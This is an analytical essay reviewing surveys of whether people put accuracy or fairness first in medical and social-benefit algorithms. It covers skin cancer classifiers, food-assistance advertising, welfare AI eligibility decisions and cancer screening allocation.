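The belief that people want medical systems to be accurate above all comes largely from the 2019 study by Srivastava and colleagues. Most of the paper is about an experiment on what people regard as discriminatory, and only its short survey on giving up accuracy for equality is relevant to this belief.

### Which algorithm is more discriminatory?

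The researchers registered three hypotheses before collecting data. They expected most people to want equal false negative or false positive rates across groups for predictions of reoffending, and equal accuracy across groups for skin cancer. They also expected people to care more about accuracy, and less about equality, when the stakes were high. The first two hypotheses were wrong.

For each scenario, the researchers recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each test, participants had to pick the more discriminatory of two algorithms and explain their choice. Every test used the same ten imaginary people. Dasch, Rice and colleagues, in *Opportunities for a More Interdisciplinary Approach to Perceptions of Fairness*, list them as three white men, two white women, two Black men and three Black women.

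There were 9,262 possible tests. In random order, it would have taken about 600 of them to identify the fairness measure a participant was following. The researchers needed at most 20, because a program used each answer to select the next test. The program started by giving a probability of one quarter to each of the four fairness measures defined earlier. It then calculated how unequal each algorithm was on each measure:

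inequality = 1/(2n) × Σ [(b / μ)² − 1]

Here n is the number of groups, b is one group's value on the measure, and μ is the average of the groups' values. The disease classifier described earlier flags 36% of one group and 18% of the other, so its inequality on demographic parity is 0.056. It misses 10% of ill people in each group, so its inequality on false negatives is zero. The program modelled each participant as picking the algorithm with more inequality on her preferred measure, with some random error. After each answer, it raised the probability of the measures that had predicted that answer, then chose the next test to best distinguish between the remaining measures.

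The program matched 80% of participants to demographic parity in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario, counting only matches with a probability above 80%. It matched 3% of participants to equal accuracy in the cancer scenario and none in the crime scenario. Most of the others matched no measure.

None of this shows how people weigh accuracy against fairness, because the two algorithms in every test were equally accurate overall, so participants had no way to show that they put accuracy first. The result counts against one version of the popular claim, in which people apply different fairness measures in different domains, because the same measure ranked first for both a courtroom and a clinic.

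Demographic parity's lead in the cancer scenario may be fragile, however. Participants may have favoured it because it is the easiest measure to see. A typical explanation was that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", which ignores who actually reoffended. In a smaller trial, the researchers displayed the gap on every measure so that participants did not have to work it out. Demographic parity then fitted the choices of 17 of 20 people for crime but only 9 of 20 for cancer.

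In another run, with 50 people per scenario, the researchers removed demographic parity from the candidate fairness definitions. About half the participants then matched none of the remaining definitions. For cancer, 28% matched equal accuracy and 18% matched equal false positive rates. Nobody matched equal false negative rates, although a missed cancer is the error most likely to be fatal.

### Cancer against flu

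The survey described three algorithms and asked which was morally the most desirable to use.

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94% | 89% | 99% | 10 points |
| Second | 91% | 90% | 92% | 2 points |
| Third | 86% | 86% | 86% | none |

Srivastava and colleagues found that participants gave more weight to accuracy, and less to equality, when the medical task was diagnosing skin cancer than when it was diagnosing flu. For skin cancer, participants were told that a missed case could shorten a patient's life and that a false alarm could lead to risky treatment. For flu, the worst outcomes were an unnecessary visit to the doctor or a longer spell of severe symptoms, lasting two weeks at most. In criminal justice, participants also cared more about accuracy when predictions set jail time, where a mistake could mean at least a year in prison, than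 when predictions set bail, where it could mean having to put up $2,000. The study's text gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so the effect of stakes could be slight or very large.

Comparing cancer with flu is a natural way to test the argument from stakes, and the result fits its prediction. But the researchers included no benefits scenario, so the comparison provides no direct evidence of how judgements differ between medicine and social benefits.

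The scenarios differed in more than their stakes. Health professionals would use the cancer predictions to plan treatment, whereas patients would use the flu predictions to decide whether to see a doctor. The jail question was about future crimes, and the bail question was about missed court hearings. Any of these differences could have affected the answers. Dasch and colleagues also note that the study does not explain why context changes people's preferences, and they call for follow-up analysis.

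The participants were also unusual. Across the study, 74% were liberal, compared with 33% of Americans, and two thirds were between 25 and 40. They had no personal stake in the answer, and Srivastava and colleagues accept that people might choose differently if an algorithm could one day decide their own case.

### What it means to reject the equal algorithm

Suppose participants score each algorithm by its accuracy minus λ times the accuracy gap between women and men. The scores are then

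- first: 94 − 10λ
- second: 91 − 2λ
- third: 86

The first algorithm is best for people with λ below 0.375, the second for those with λ between 0.375 and 2.5, and the third only for those with λ above 2.5. Participants who reject the third algorithm may have reasons other than putting accuracy first. The columns for women and men show that it is worse for both sexes than either of the others. Replacing the first algorithm with the third would add 3 mistakes for every hundred women and 13 for every hundred men, so a participant who cares a great deal about how well the system serves women has good reason to reject it.

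When two groups are the same size, accuracy for the worse-off group equals overall accuracy minus half the gap between the groups. A person with λ = 0.5 therefore scores each algorithm only by its accuracy for the worse-off group. In this survey, she would pick the second algorithm, which is right for 90% of women. To prefer the third, a person needs a λ five times as high and must value equality enough to accept more mistakes for both women and men.

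Few theories of justice support choosing the third algorithm. It benefits nobody, so neither someone who gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off nor someone who wants every group to be served well enough has a reason to choose it. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many standard methods for making algorithms fair rely on levelling down, and that this is especially hard to defend in medicine, where good performance is valuable in itself. They propose setting a minimum standard for each group instead. If the standard were 90% accuracy, only the second algorithm would pass. The first would fail by one percentage point for women, and the third would fail for everyone.

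The third algorithm would lead to more missed cancers. One could still defend it on the ground that if men suffered as many mistakes as women, more people would demand a better system, but there is no guarantee that one would arrive. This defence is more plausible for flu, where waiting would harm patients less.

Dislike of levelling down could also explain the difference between cancer and flu. Choosing the third algorithm for the sake of equality does little harm when a mistake means a few more days in bed, but it is reckless when a mistake can kill. People could therefore reject that algorithm for cancer while being just as willing as they are for flu to give up some accuracy for men to improve it for women.

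The survey gave them little chance to show such willingness. Moving from the first algorithm to the second raises accuracy by one point for women and lowers it by seven for men, which is a poor trade even for someone who cares about the gap. A more revealing survey would include a fairer algorithm that clearly helps the group doing worse. For example, one algorithm could be right for 84% of women and 98% of men, and another for 89% of both. The second is 2 points less accurate overall but 5 points better for women, and anyone with λ above about 0.14 should prefer it. If people accepted that trade for flu but refused it for cancer, levelling down could not explain the difference.

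### Accuracy against doctors, explanations and data

Other surveys have asked people to weigh the accuracy of medical AI against features such as a doctor's involvement or an explanation of the result. People usually value accuracy, but its rank among these features depends heavily on how bad the worst option is.

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 1,027 Danish adults to choose between hospital AI systems twelve times each. From the choices they estimated how much each feature contributed:

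| Feature | Share of total importance |
|---|---|
| Whether a physician is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How well someone can explain the decision | 27.3% |
| Whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% |
| Performance | 6.6% |
| Diagnosis or treatment planning | 3.0% |
| Severity of the diseases it is used for | 1.5% |

Every system in the Danish survey performed at least as well as a physician, so the results do not establish that Danes care twice as much about fairness as about accuracy in medicine. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that performance would probably have counted for more if some systems had been worse. Respondents also judged the importance of testing for discrimination, which is different from judging a small gap between groups, and they were not told what such a test might find or whether fixing the problem would reduce accuracy. They cared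 little whether hospitals limited AI to less severe diseases, but they might still demand more accuracy for severe ones, so the low figure for severity does not refute the argument from stakes.

Performance mattered most in an American survey that included poorly performing AI systems. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one from each pair. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI outperformed a specialist than if it did worse than a general practitioner. The presence of a clinician added 18.4 points. Training the AI on data representative of the US population added 11.9 points, compared with giving no information about the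 data.

The Danish and American results are more consistent than their rankings suggest. Much of the effect of accuracy in the American study came from people avoiding an AI that was worse than a general practitioner. Raising accuracy from a general practitioner's level to above a specialist's added only 13.4 points, about as much as representative data did. People may insist that a system be as good as a doctor, and then treat further accuracy as one advantage among several.

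Bracic and colleagues also found that people did not penalise an AI trained on "disproportionately white, male, and wealthy" data, compared with one they knew nothing about. Respondents may have assumed that undescribed data are skewed anyway, or they may not have connected skewed data with wrong diagnoses, since the survey did not say that anyone would get worse results.

*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Pearce, Carter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 802 people in Australia who were eligible for breast screening. The AI systems they considered were more accurate than 75%, 85%, 95% or all radiologists, and the data used to build and check the systems represented all, most or about half of women. Each extra percentage point in the share of radiologists that the AI outperformed added 0.022 to a programme's appeal, while data that represented about half of women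 instead of all of them subtracted 0.231. Respondents would therefore have accepted a drop of about 10 percentage points in the share of radiologists outperformed in return for data that represented all women instead of about half.

That figure does not necessarily show how much accuracy people would give up for fairness, because representation describes the data, and the survey gave no information about how well the AI worked for different groups. A woman who wants the data to represent all women may simply want the system to work for her.

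Accuracy did not come first for the sample as a whole either. Outperforming all radiologists rather than 75% of them raised an AI's appeal by about 0.55. Ownership by an international company instead of the health department lowered it by 0.84, and removing human readers altogether lowered it by 1.15. These averages describe few respondents well, because Pearce and colleagues found three very different groups. For 40%, whom they labelled "accuracy above all", accuracy was the most important feature, though representation mattered somewhat too. Another 42% were strongly against AI, and the remaining 18% were concerned about it.

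*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (Hekler and Buettner, 2026) discusses a survey in which dermatology patients ranked explainability above accuracy. Explainability accounted for 26.6% of the weight in their choices and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before (29.5% against 16.0%). The Danish explanation does not apply here, because the options included an AI that was worse than the average dermatologist. Dermatologists who took the same survey put accuracy first.

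Hekler and Buettner contrast these patients with members of British citizens' juries, most of whom preferred accuracy to explanation in healthcare when they had to choose. The two findings may conflict less than they seem to, because people may want explanations partly to help get the diagnosis right. An explanation gives a patient or doctor a chance to catch a mistake in a particular case. Higher accuracy does reassure people somewhat. In another study that Hekler and Buettner cite, 76.6% of participants were uncomfortable with an AI that was 90% accurate but could not be explained, compared with 57.8% when its accuracy was above 98%.

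Some of the strongest-looking evidence that people put accuracy first comes from surveys that did not ask them to weigh it against fairness. Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, presented hospital scenarios to 3,030 people drawn at random from Germany's population. Reliability affected their ratings more than transparency, cost or the AI's independence from doctors, but the scenarios did not vary in fairness. In a British survey, *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 79% of 146 respondents agreed that they did not mind how long a child's scan took to read and just wanted the reading to be as accurate as possible. However, 58% agreed that they just wanted the results as quickly as possible, so at least 37% must have agreed with both statements. Agreement with the first statement is therefore weak evidence of what people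 would give up for accuracy.

### Unequal performance between groups

A few recent studies ask about unequal performance directly. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, had 85 participants judge systems that predict cancer in patients of two unnamed races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate, with three times as much data for Race A. Participants rated the fairness of three combined systems:

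- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% for both
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B

When the separate models performed equally well, or participants had no information about them, participants preferred systems that were equally accurate for both races. When the models differed in performance, participants tended to judge it fairer to keep the difference.

A simple preference for accuracy cannot explain this, because the second and third systems both get 83% of cases right overall if the two races are equally numerous. Participants seem to have objected to lowering accuracy for Race A by 5 points to raise it by 5 points for Race B, once they believed that the original difference had a legitimate cause. The paper is unclear about what counts as legitimate. According to its abstract, people accepted differences especially when these matched the imbalance in the data, but according to its introduction,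 they found differences less acceptable when they blamed biased or imbalanced data collection. Tong and colleagues recruited through a computer science department, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, and these participants may be unusually ready to accept that a model with less data performs worse.

*From Awareness to Action* (2026) surveyed about 70 public-health researchers. Most (84%) would accept some loss of accuracy for the sake of fairness, usually a small one, and only 10% would accept none. They ranked ensuring that recommendations were not worse for any income group above making them equal across groups. That order fits a dislike of levelling down if "not worse" means no worse than before. If it means no worse than for other groups, the two priorities are nearly the same.

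Closing a gap can require a medical system to take group membership into account, and most Americans seem willing to allow that. *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, a nationally representative survey, found that most people wanted physicians to use all available information, including race. This looks like support for accuracy, but not for an equal treatment algorithm, which ignores group membership. In medicine, the more accurate system may be the one that treats groups differently. Black and Hispanic respondents were more likely than white and Asian respondents to oppose the use of race.

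Patients also differ in how much they trust a system to work for them. *Patient perceptions of artificial intelligence integration in dermatology* found that Black patients and patients with darker skin had a less favourable view of AI in skin care, even after adjustment for income, education and experience with technology. If a skin cancer classifier is less accurate on dark skin, these patients bear the extra mistakes. A representative survey includes them only in proportion to their share of the population, so a majority of respondents could favour the most accurate classifier even if most of the patients it serves worst would choose another.

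## What people ask of automated decisions about social benefits

An agency that runs a social benefit decides whether each applicant meets the legal requirements, and it also allocates scarce resources, such as places on a training course or money for publicity.

Automated systems in social benefits can decide who is entitled to help or how to distribute limited help. People who say that the public wants fairness first in benefits rarely specify which of these decisions they mean. The clearest evidence for their claim concerns distribution, where fairness competes with the number of people an agency can help and accuracy is barely at issue. When researchers have asked about entitlement, people have mostly defended one kind of accuracy, which is that the agency should not refuse anyone who is entitled.

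### Advertising food assistance to Spanish speakers

Code for America, a non-profit, runs GetCalFresh, a website that helps Californians apply for SNAP, the federal programme once known as food stamps. It finds many applicants through Google advertisements and spends about $400 a day on them in San Diego. About 23% of adults below the poverty line there mainly speak Spanish, but with Google's default settings, Spanish speakers made up only about 7% of the people who applied through the ads, because reaching them costs more.

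Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, ran ads in both languages to measure the difference. They then worked out how many applicants a day each way of splitting the budget would bring in:

| Budget spent on Spanish ads | English speakers | Spanish speakers | Total | Spanish share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
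| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| 40% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 22% |
| All | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

Spending 40% of the budget on Spanish ads brings Spanish speakers' share of applicants close to the 23% needed for demographic parity. It adds 4 Spanish speakers but loses 12 English speakers, so the total number of applicants falls by about a fifth.

The researchers put choices like these to 1,532 Democrats and Republicans, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. Each person compared six ways of splitting the budget, two at a time. Some saw the costs in the table, some saw milder costs, and others saw invented costs that made English speakers equally or more expensive to reach. With the costs in the table, an estimated 27% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans preferred the split that produced the most applicants, and the figures were almost the same with milder costs. Most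 people in both parties were therefore willing to lose some applicants to reach more Spanish speakers. Among Democrats, the split nearest to 23% won more comparisons than any other.

Most people in both parties made the opposite choice when the researchers asked whether to recruit one Spanish speaker or several English speakers (three in the milder version, six in the other). They chose the English speakers. Part of the reason may be that the daily figures in the table imply a loss of about three English speakers for each extra Spanish speaker, half the loss in the six-for-one question. The question also didn't include how many Spanish speakers were already applying, so respondents had no gap between the groups to close. Anyone who valued each Spanish speaker at a fixed number of English speakers would always have picked the most extreme split on offer, yet many respondents picked one in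 the middle. People would choose this way if they were willing to give up more English speakers per Spanish speaker when the gap was large, and fewer as it closed.

Parity was an easy choice in this survey because respondents knew the 23% figure, which gave them an obvious target, and because an English speaker who never sees an ad can still apply for food assistance. Koenecke and colleagues concede that people may have given answers they thought the researchers wanted, or sided with the smaller group because it was smaller. They did not translate the survey into Spanish or seek out people who receive food assistance.

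The answers also do not show a general commitment to equality between groups. In the same survey, only 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported affirmative action in the workplace. Not all of the 48% of Republicans who chose the split with the most applicants were committed to efficiency, either. When English speakers were the more expensive group to reach, Republicans were still the most likely to favour the split with the most English speakers, even though it now produced the fewest applicants.

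### Choosing who gets a service

People who must choose between two individuals have no way to ask for equal shares between groups. Their choices reveal which facts about a person they think should count. Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021), in *Who Gets What, According to Whom?*, gave 747 Americans ten such choices each, about one of four services:

| | Higher severity | Lower severity |
|---|---|---|
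| Social work | Housing for people with nowhere to live | A small grant for college courses |
| Covid care | A treatment or ventilator that could save a life | A device that relieves mild discomfort |

The fictional candidates varied randomly in age, race, children, criminal history, health, occupation, upbringing and political party. The four services combine two domains with two levels of stakes, so the design comes close to separating the effects of domain and stakes.

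The service mattered, but neither the stakes nor whether it was medical or social had a consistent effect. Participants favoured 70-year-olds for housing (a high-stakes social service) and pain relief (a low-stakes medical one), but disfavoured them for the college grant and the life-saving treatment. Growing up poor counted in a candidate's favour for housing but not for Covid treatment. Having children and having no record of violent crime helped candidates for every service.

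Participants mostly ignored race when a description mentioned it. But they penalised people with criminal records in all four settings, and Hannan and colleagues point out that in the United States a system based on criminal records would carry racial inequality into its decisions. So someone can believe that race should not matter and still prefer a rule that creates a gap between racial groups.

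The researchers also varied the wording, asking half the participants which choice was "most fair" and the others who should get or lose the service. The wording made a statistically significant difference only for the college grant. If people take "fair" to mean little more than "right", surveys that ask whether an algorithm is fair may be measuring general approval.

The participants were not representative (58% leaned towards the Democrats), and they allocated services themselves, with no algorithm or errors to consider. The study is evidence against a sharp division between medicine and social services, but it provides no evidence about how much accuracy people would give up.

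### Deservingness as a rival to group equality

Many of these choices look like judgements about who deserves help, and in research on the welfare state deservingness is a more established idea than equality between groups. van Oorschot (2000), in *Who should get what, and why?*, proposed five criteria by which people judge claimants:

- Control: whether the person is to blame for needing help.
- Attitude: whether the person is grateful and compliant.
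- Reciprocity: whether the person has contributed to others or is trying to.
- Identity: whether the person belongs to the same group as whoever is judging.
- Need: how much hardship the person faces.

In *Who should get what and why?*, Laenen and Roosma write that people rate whole categories of recipients, such as the elderly and the unemployed, on these criteria.

Knotz, Gandenberger and colleagues (2021), in *A Recast Framework for Welfare Deservingness Perceptions*, tested the criteria on 360 people in the United States and 400 in Germany. Each participant read descriptions of eight unemployed men, all 35 years old and previously on average pay, and decided what percentage of his old salary each man should receive. A man who had resigned got about 10 percentage points less than one who had been laid off by his company, and not looking for work also lowered a man's share by about 10 points.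 Men who had paid contributions for eight years got more than those who had paid for one. Gratitude made almost no difference. Knotz and colleagues therefore dropped attitude from the list of criteria and counted present effort separately from past contributions. Need mattered less than one might expect. Only a man supporting a partner and three children clearly received more than a man with no dependants.

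Respondents gave most immigrants less than natives. The exceptions were Austrians in Germany and Mexicans in the United States, where even Canadians received less.

Deservingness can conflict with equality between groups. People who apply the identity criterion think an immigrant should get less than a native in the same position. The reciprocity criterion can lead to a similar gap indirectly, because a rule that rewards long contribution records will usually pay recent immigrants less, even if nobody who wrote or applied it considered where claimants were born. When a respondent says that benefits should be fair, she may mean that hard-working people should get more, and she may regard the resulting gap between groups as fair too. A survey that offers equality between groups as the only form of fairness would record her as putting accuracy first or not caring about fairness.

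The criteria also apply to medicine, though perhaps with different weights. Knotz and colleagues cite research in which medical need strongly affected how much people seemed to deserve health care, and other work in which people assumed that the sick had less control over their situation than the unemployed. But blame affects medical decisions too, as in the research Miller describes, and some people discriminate against foreigners who need medical care.

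Deservingness matters mainly in writing the rules and dividing scarce resources. Once legislators have decided that immigrants with five years' residence qualify, a caseworker who refuses one of them as undeserving has made a mistake.

### Faster decisions and more wrongful refusals

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) is the most informative research on eligibility decisions. Its three studies, with 3,249 participants in total, measured how many extra wrongful refusals people would accept in return for quicker decisions.

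In the first study, in February 2022, 987 Americans compared a public servant with an AI program for deciding on benefits. The public servant took eight weeks on average, while the AI was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more wrongful refusals. Participants rated 36 combinations of speed and error on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Half answered for themselves, and on average they would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals to get a decision one week sooner.

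The second study, in September 2022, asked 1,462 people in the UK about Universal Credit. The public servant took four weeks to decide, while the AI was up to three weeks faster but wrongly refused up to 20% more claims. People would accept an increase of 5 percentage points in wrongful refusals to get a decision one week sooner. Dong and colleagues had predicted that they would accept a smaller increase.

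The third study, in December 2024, was a conjoint experiment in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. It set the usual wait at 40 working days and public servants' rate of wrongful refusal at 30%. Participants would accept about 0.2% more wrongful refusals for each 1% cut in the wait.

The British figure is twice the first American one, but that does not mean the British care half as much about wrongful refusals. A week is a quarter of a four-week wait and only an eighth of an eight-week wait. When the saving is expressed as a share of the wait, the three studies agree closely:

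| Study | Usual wait | Extra wrongful refusals accepted per week saved | Per 1% of the wait saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, February 2022 | 8 weeks | 2.4% | 0.19% |
| UK, September 2022 | 4 weeks | 5% | 0.20% |
| US, December 2024 | 40 working days | about 2.5% | 0.2% |

People seem to have judged the time saved in proportion to the wait. If so, neither 2.4 nor 5 is a fixed value for a week saved, and an agency that usually takes two weeks could not rely on either number.

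It is also unclear what participants took "5% more" to mean. In the first two studies, Dong and colleagues treat it as 5 percentage points, but participants had no starting rate to add it to. In the third study it was explicitly a relative increase, so 10% more meant a rise from 30% to 33%. Among 1,000 people entitled to a benefit, an increase of 2.4 percentage points means 24 more wrongful refusals for each week saved, whereas a relative increase of 2.4% on a starting rate of 30% means about 7.

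Even so, participants cared far more about avoiding wrongful refusals than about speed. In the third study, halving the wait made non-claimants 19 percentage points more likely to choose a program and claimants 11 points more likely. Raising the wrongful refusal rate by half, to 45%, made non-claimants 64 points less likely to choose it and claimants 58 points less likely. In the British study, participants also said how each program would affect their trust in the government if it replaced public servants. Their answers were more closely related to the rate of wrongful refusals than to the time saved.

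### An error that is also an injustice

Dong and colleagues define accuracy only in terms of wrongful refusals, which an agency could eliminate by paying everyone who applied. Participants never had to weigh wrongful refusals against payments to people who were not entitled, so we cannot tell from the results how they would balance the two.

Wrongly refusing someone a benefit is an error, and it also denies them a legal right. A participant who rejects a faster system because it refuses too many entitled people is therefore asking for both accuracy and fairness, and it would be wrong to record her as preferring one to the other.

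The two can still come apart when the refusals fall unevenly on different groups. Suppose 800 people from a majority group and 200 from a minority are all entitled to a benefit, and an agency can choose between three systems:

| System | Majority wrongly refused | Minority wrongly refused | Total wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 (5%) | 30 (15%) | 70 |
| Second | 72 (9%) | 18 (9%) | 90 |
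| Third | 40 (5%) | 20 (10%) | 60 |

The second system has no group gap, but it wrongly refuses 20 more people than the first. It isn't levelling down, because 12 members of the minority now get their money, but 32 members of the majority lose theirs, and each of them has the same complaint against the agency as those 12 had. Someone who thinks all wrongful refusals are equally wrong will prefer the first system, while someone who thinks it is a further wrong for one group to suffer them three times as often may prefer the second. The second system is better for anyone whose exchange rate is above 0.2, meaning that they would give up more than 0.2 points of accuracy among entitled people to close the gap by one point.

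The third system is better than the first on both counts and leaves nobody worse off. A person would prefer the second to the third only if their exchange rate were above 0.6.

Dong and colleagues did not vary gaps between social groups, so their results cannot show which of these systems people would choose. A survey built around such a table would test the "fairness first" claim for eligibility decisions much more directly. Most of the evidence for the claim comes from studies of allocation, in which nobody loses a legal right.

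### Claimants and everyone else

Claimants were less willing than other people to let AI decide. On a scale of 0 to 100, their ratings were on average 5.9 points lower in the first American study and 5.7 points lower in the British study. These differences are modest and easy to miss in an overall average. If a fifth of a sample are claimants who score 5.9 points below the rest, they lower the average by only about 1 point.

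Non-claimants also misjudged what claimants wanted. In the first two studies, Dong and colleagues asked half the participants to answer as they thought the other group would. In the United States, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8. In Britain, the researchers paid participants 3 pence for each prediction within 5 points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still overestimated by 4.2 points, but claimants' error of 0.9 points could have been due to chance. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon.

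In the third study, claimants gave wrongful refusals about 9% less weight than non-claimants did, and gave speed about half as much weight. This does not support the explanation that claimants are reluctant because they have more to lose from a wrongful refusal. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants care about something else, which non-claimants fail to recognise. Another possibility is that claimants answered a little less consistently, which would shrink both weights but would not explain why the weight on speed shrank so much more.

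Claimants might care whether they can reach a human being. Big Issue's *DWP's 'unhealthy' AI obsession is trapping people in poverty, Amnesty report finds* describes complaints that the DWP's technology leaves disabled people, low-income families and people with limited digital access in "bureaucratic limbo". Amnesty International is a campaigning organisation, and its report does not measure how common such experiences are. But if someone cannot complete an online form, a faster or more accurate decision will not solve that problem.

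In the British study, half the participants learned that claimants could appeal to a public servant against the AI's decision. They believed this, but it did not significantly change their preferences, perhaps because an appeal is little comfort to a household that needs the money this month.

Procedure may still matter. When the AI in the British study was exactly as fast and as accurate as public servants, participants still leaned slightly towards the public servants, with an average rating of 45.4. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between automated hiring systems. They varied procedural features, such as independent audits for bias, separately from the rate of wrongful rejection. Job seekers did not value these features appreciably more when wrongful rejections were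 common, which suggests that they wanted them for more than catching errors. However, rejected job seekers have no legal right to the job, so benefit claimants may think differently.

There is still little research on claimants. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2025) reports that Dong and colleagues are continuing their project in Denmark, where the national statistics office will help them reach vulnerable groups. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that only 18% of 3,513 UK residents surveyed knew of the use of AI for welfare benefits, while 93% had heard of driverless cars.

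### Employment services and child welfare in three countries

Social services also use automated systems for decisions other than whether to grant money. *Automation scenarios* (Kaun, Larsson and Masso, 2024) reports a survey of 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden, carried out in late 2021. The survey described three systems. One sorted job seekers into training programmes using a questionnaire they filled in at home, without meeting a civil servant. Another estimated the risk that a child would come to harm in the family, and a high score led to an interview with the parents. The third used facial recognition and online data to predict crime.

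Respondents rated three statements about each system from 1 to 4. Higher averages mean a more favourable view, and 2.5 is the midpoint.

| System | Stated accuracy | Estonia | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting job seekers | None given | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.35 |
| Child welfare risk | 75% | 2.85 | 2.79 | 2.90 |
| Predictive policing | 50% | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.67 |

In every country, people were least favourable to sorting job seekers, which has the lowest stakes of the three, and more favourable to a policing system that was wrong half the time. Stated accuracy alone clearly did not determine their support. The comparison is rough, because the statements differed between systems, and respondents may have cared more about protecting children or preventing crime than about how well the system worked. The differences between countries were small.

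For child welfare, the 25 mistakes in every hundred cases included both families falsely accused and children whose danger the system missed. Respondents had to react to the same combined figure whether they would tolerate many needless interviews to save one child or feared false accusations above all. The system also considered income, education and the local crime rate, so it could easily have flagged poor families more often. Kaun and colleagues did not give error rates for different groups or offer a fairer alternative.

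In most of the comparisons, people with more trust in institutions viewed the systems less favourably, once the researchers had accounted for how suitable respondents thought automation was in general. This was unexpected, because the argument from trust implies that people who trust public institutions will be comfortable with their algorithms. One possible reason is that they trust the officials whom the systems would replace.

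In all three countries, better-educated people were more sceptical about automated systems for sorting job seekers, but in Germany and Sweden they were more favourable to predictive policing. Kaun and colleagues speculate that highly educated people do not expect the police to stop them by mistake.

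## Judgements about medical resources in short supply

Like benefits agencies, health services judge individual cases and also divide scarce resources, such as organs, beds and screening budgets. Medicine is therefore a good place to test whether people's judgements depend on the domain or the task. If people prioritise accuracy or total health gains because a decision is medical, they should still do so when supplies run short. If the scarcity argument is right, shortages should make them care more about who goes without.

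### A weaker cancer test for everyone or a better one for half

Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, asked prospective jurors, medical ethicists and experts in medical decision making to choose a screening programme for people at low risk of colon cancer. The government could afford a cheap test for everyone, which would prevent 1,000 deaths, or an expensive test for half the population, which would prevent 1,100. The expensive test was better at detecting early cancers, so respondents chose between a more accurate test and wider access. Li, Wong and colleagues, in *Attitudes on cost-effectiveness and equity*, later put the same question to 881 medical students, doctors in training and practising physicians in the Boston area.

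| Respondents | Chose the test for everyone |
|---|---|
| Prospective jurors | 56% |
| Medical ethicists | 53% |
| Experts in medical decision making | 41% |
| Boston physicians | 53% |
| Boston doctors in training | 44% |
| Boston medical students | 36% |

In the original study, most of those who chose the test for everyone gave equity as their reason. Fewer thought that testing only half the population was politically impossible, or that 100 extra lives were too few to justify it. Li and colleagues had expected doctors to become less concerned with equity as their careers advanced, but found the opposite. In a Swiss study they mention, only 26% of physicians chose the programme that saved more lives.

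A majority of jurors therefore turned down the more accurate cancer test, even though it would save more lives. This refutes the idea that people always want the most health from a medical system. It does not show that scarcity made jurors care more about equality, because without the budget limit everyone could have the better test and jurors would have no choice to make.

If both halves of the population have the same risk, the test for everyone saves 500 people in each half, while the better test saves 1,100 in one half and nobody in the other. Choosing the test for everyone thus loses 600 lives in one half and saves 500 in the other, or 1.2 lives lost for each one saved. The jurors were not levelling down, because their choice would save people in the other half. Many people in the food-assistance survey accepted a much greater loss, about three for one, and we cannot tell how many jurors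 would have accepted more than 1.2.

The better test could also be fair. If officials drew lots to decide who got it, everyone would start with the same chance of being tested and a 10% higher chance of being saved than with the cheap test. The scenario did not specify how officials would choose who got the better test, and some of the Boston respondents doubted that anyone could do it without bias. A respondent who imagined the better test going to wealthy districts had a reason to reject it, but a lottery would remove that reason.

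### The pull of covering everyone

Perhaps people were attracted by the word "everyone" rather than weighing equality against lives. *Preference for Equity As a Framing Effect* (Ubel, Baron and Asch, 2001) reports that far fewer people chose the less effective test when it, too, would leave some of the population untested. Two further studies used several scenarios each about people enrolled in Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In the first, preference for equity was again stronger when the more widely available test covered the whole population than when it covered only half.

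People who traded lives for equality at a fixed rate would not produce this result. Suppose the original population is 100,000, so that the cheap test saves 10 lives per 1,000 people tested and the better test saves 22. Giving the cheap test to everyone, instead of the better test to half, saves 100 fewer lives and closes a gap of 22 lives per 1,000 between people who are tested and people who are not. If the coverage of both tests is halved, giving the cheap test to half the population, instead of the better test to a quarter, saves 50 fewer lives and narrows the gap from 22 to 10. For each reduction of 1 per 1,000 in the gap, 4.5 lives are lost in the first case and 4.2 in the second, so anyone with a fixed rate who accepts the first trade should also accept the second.

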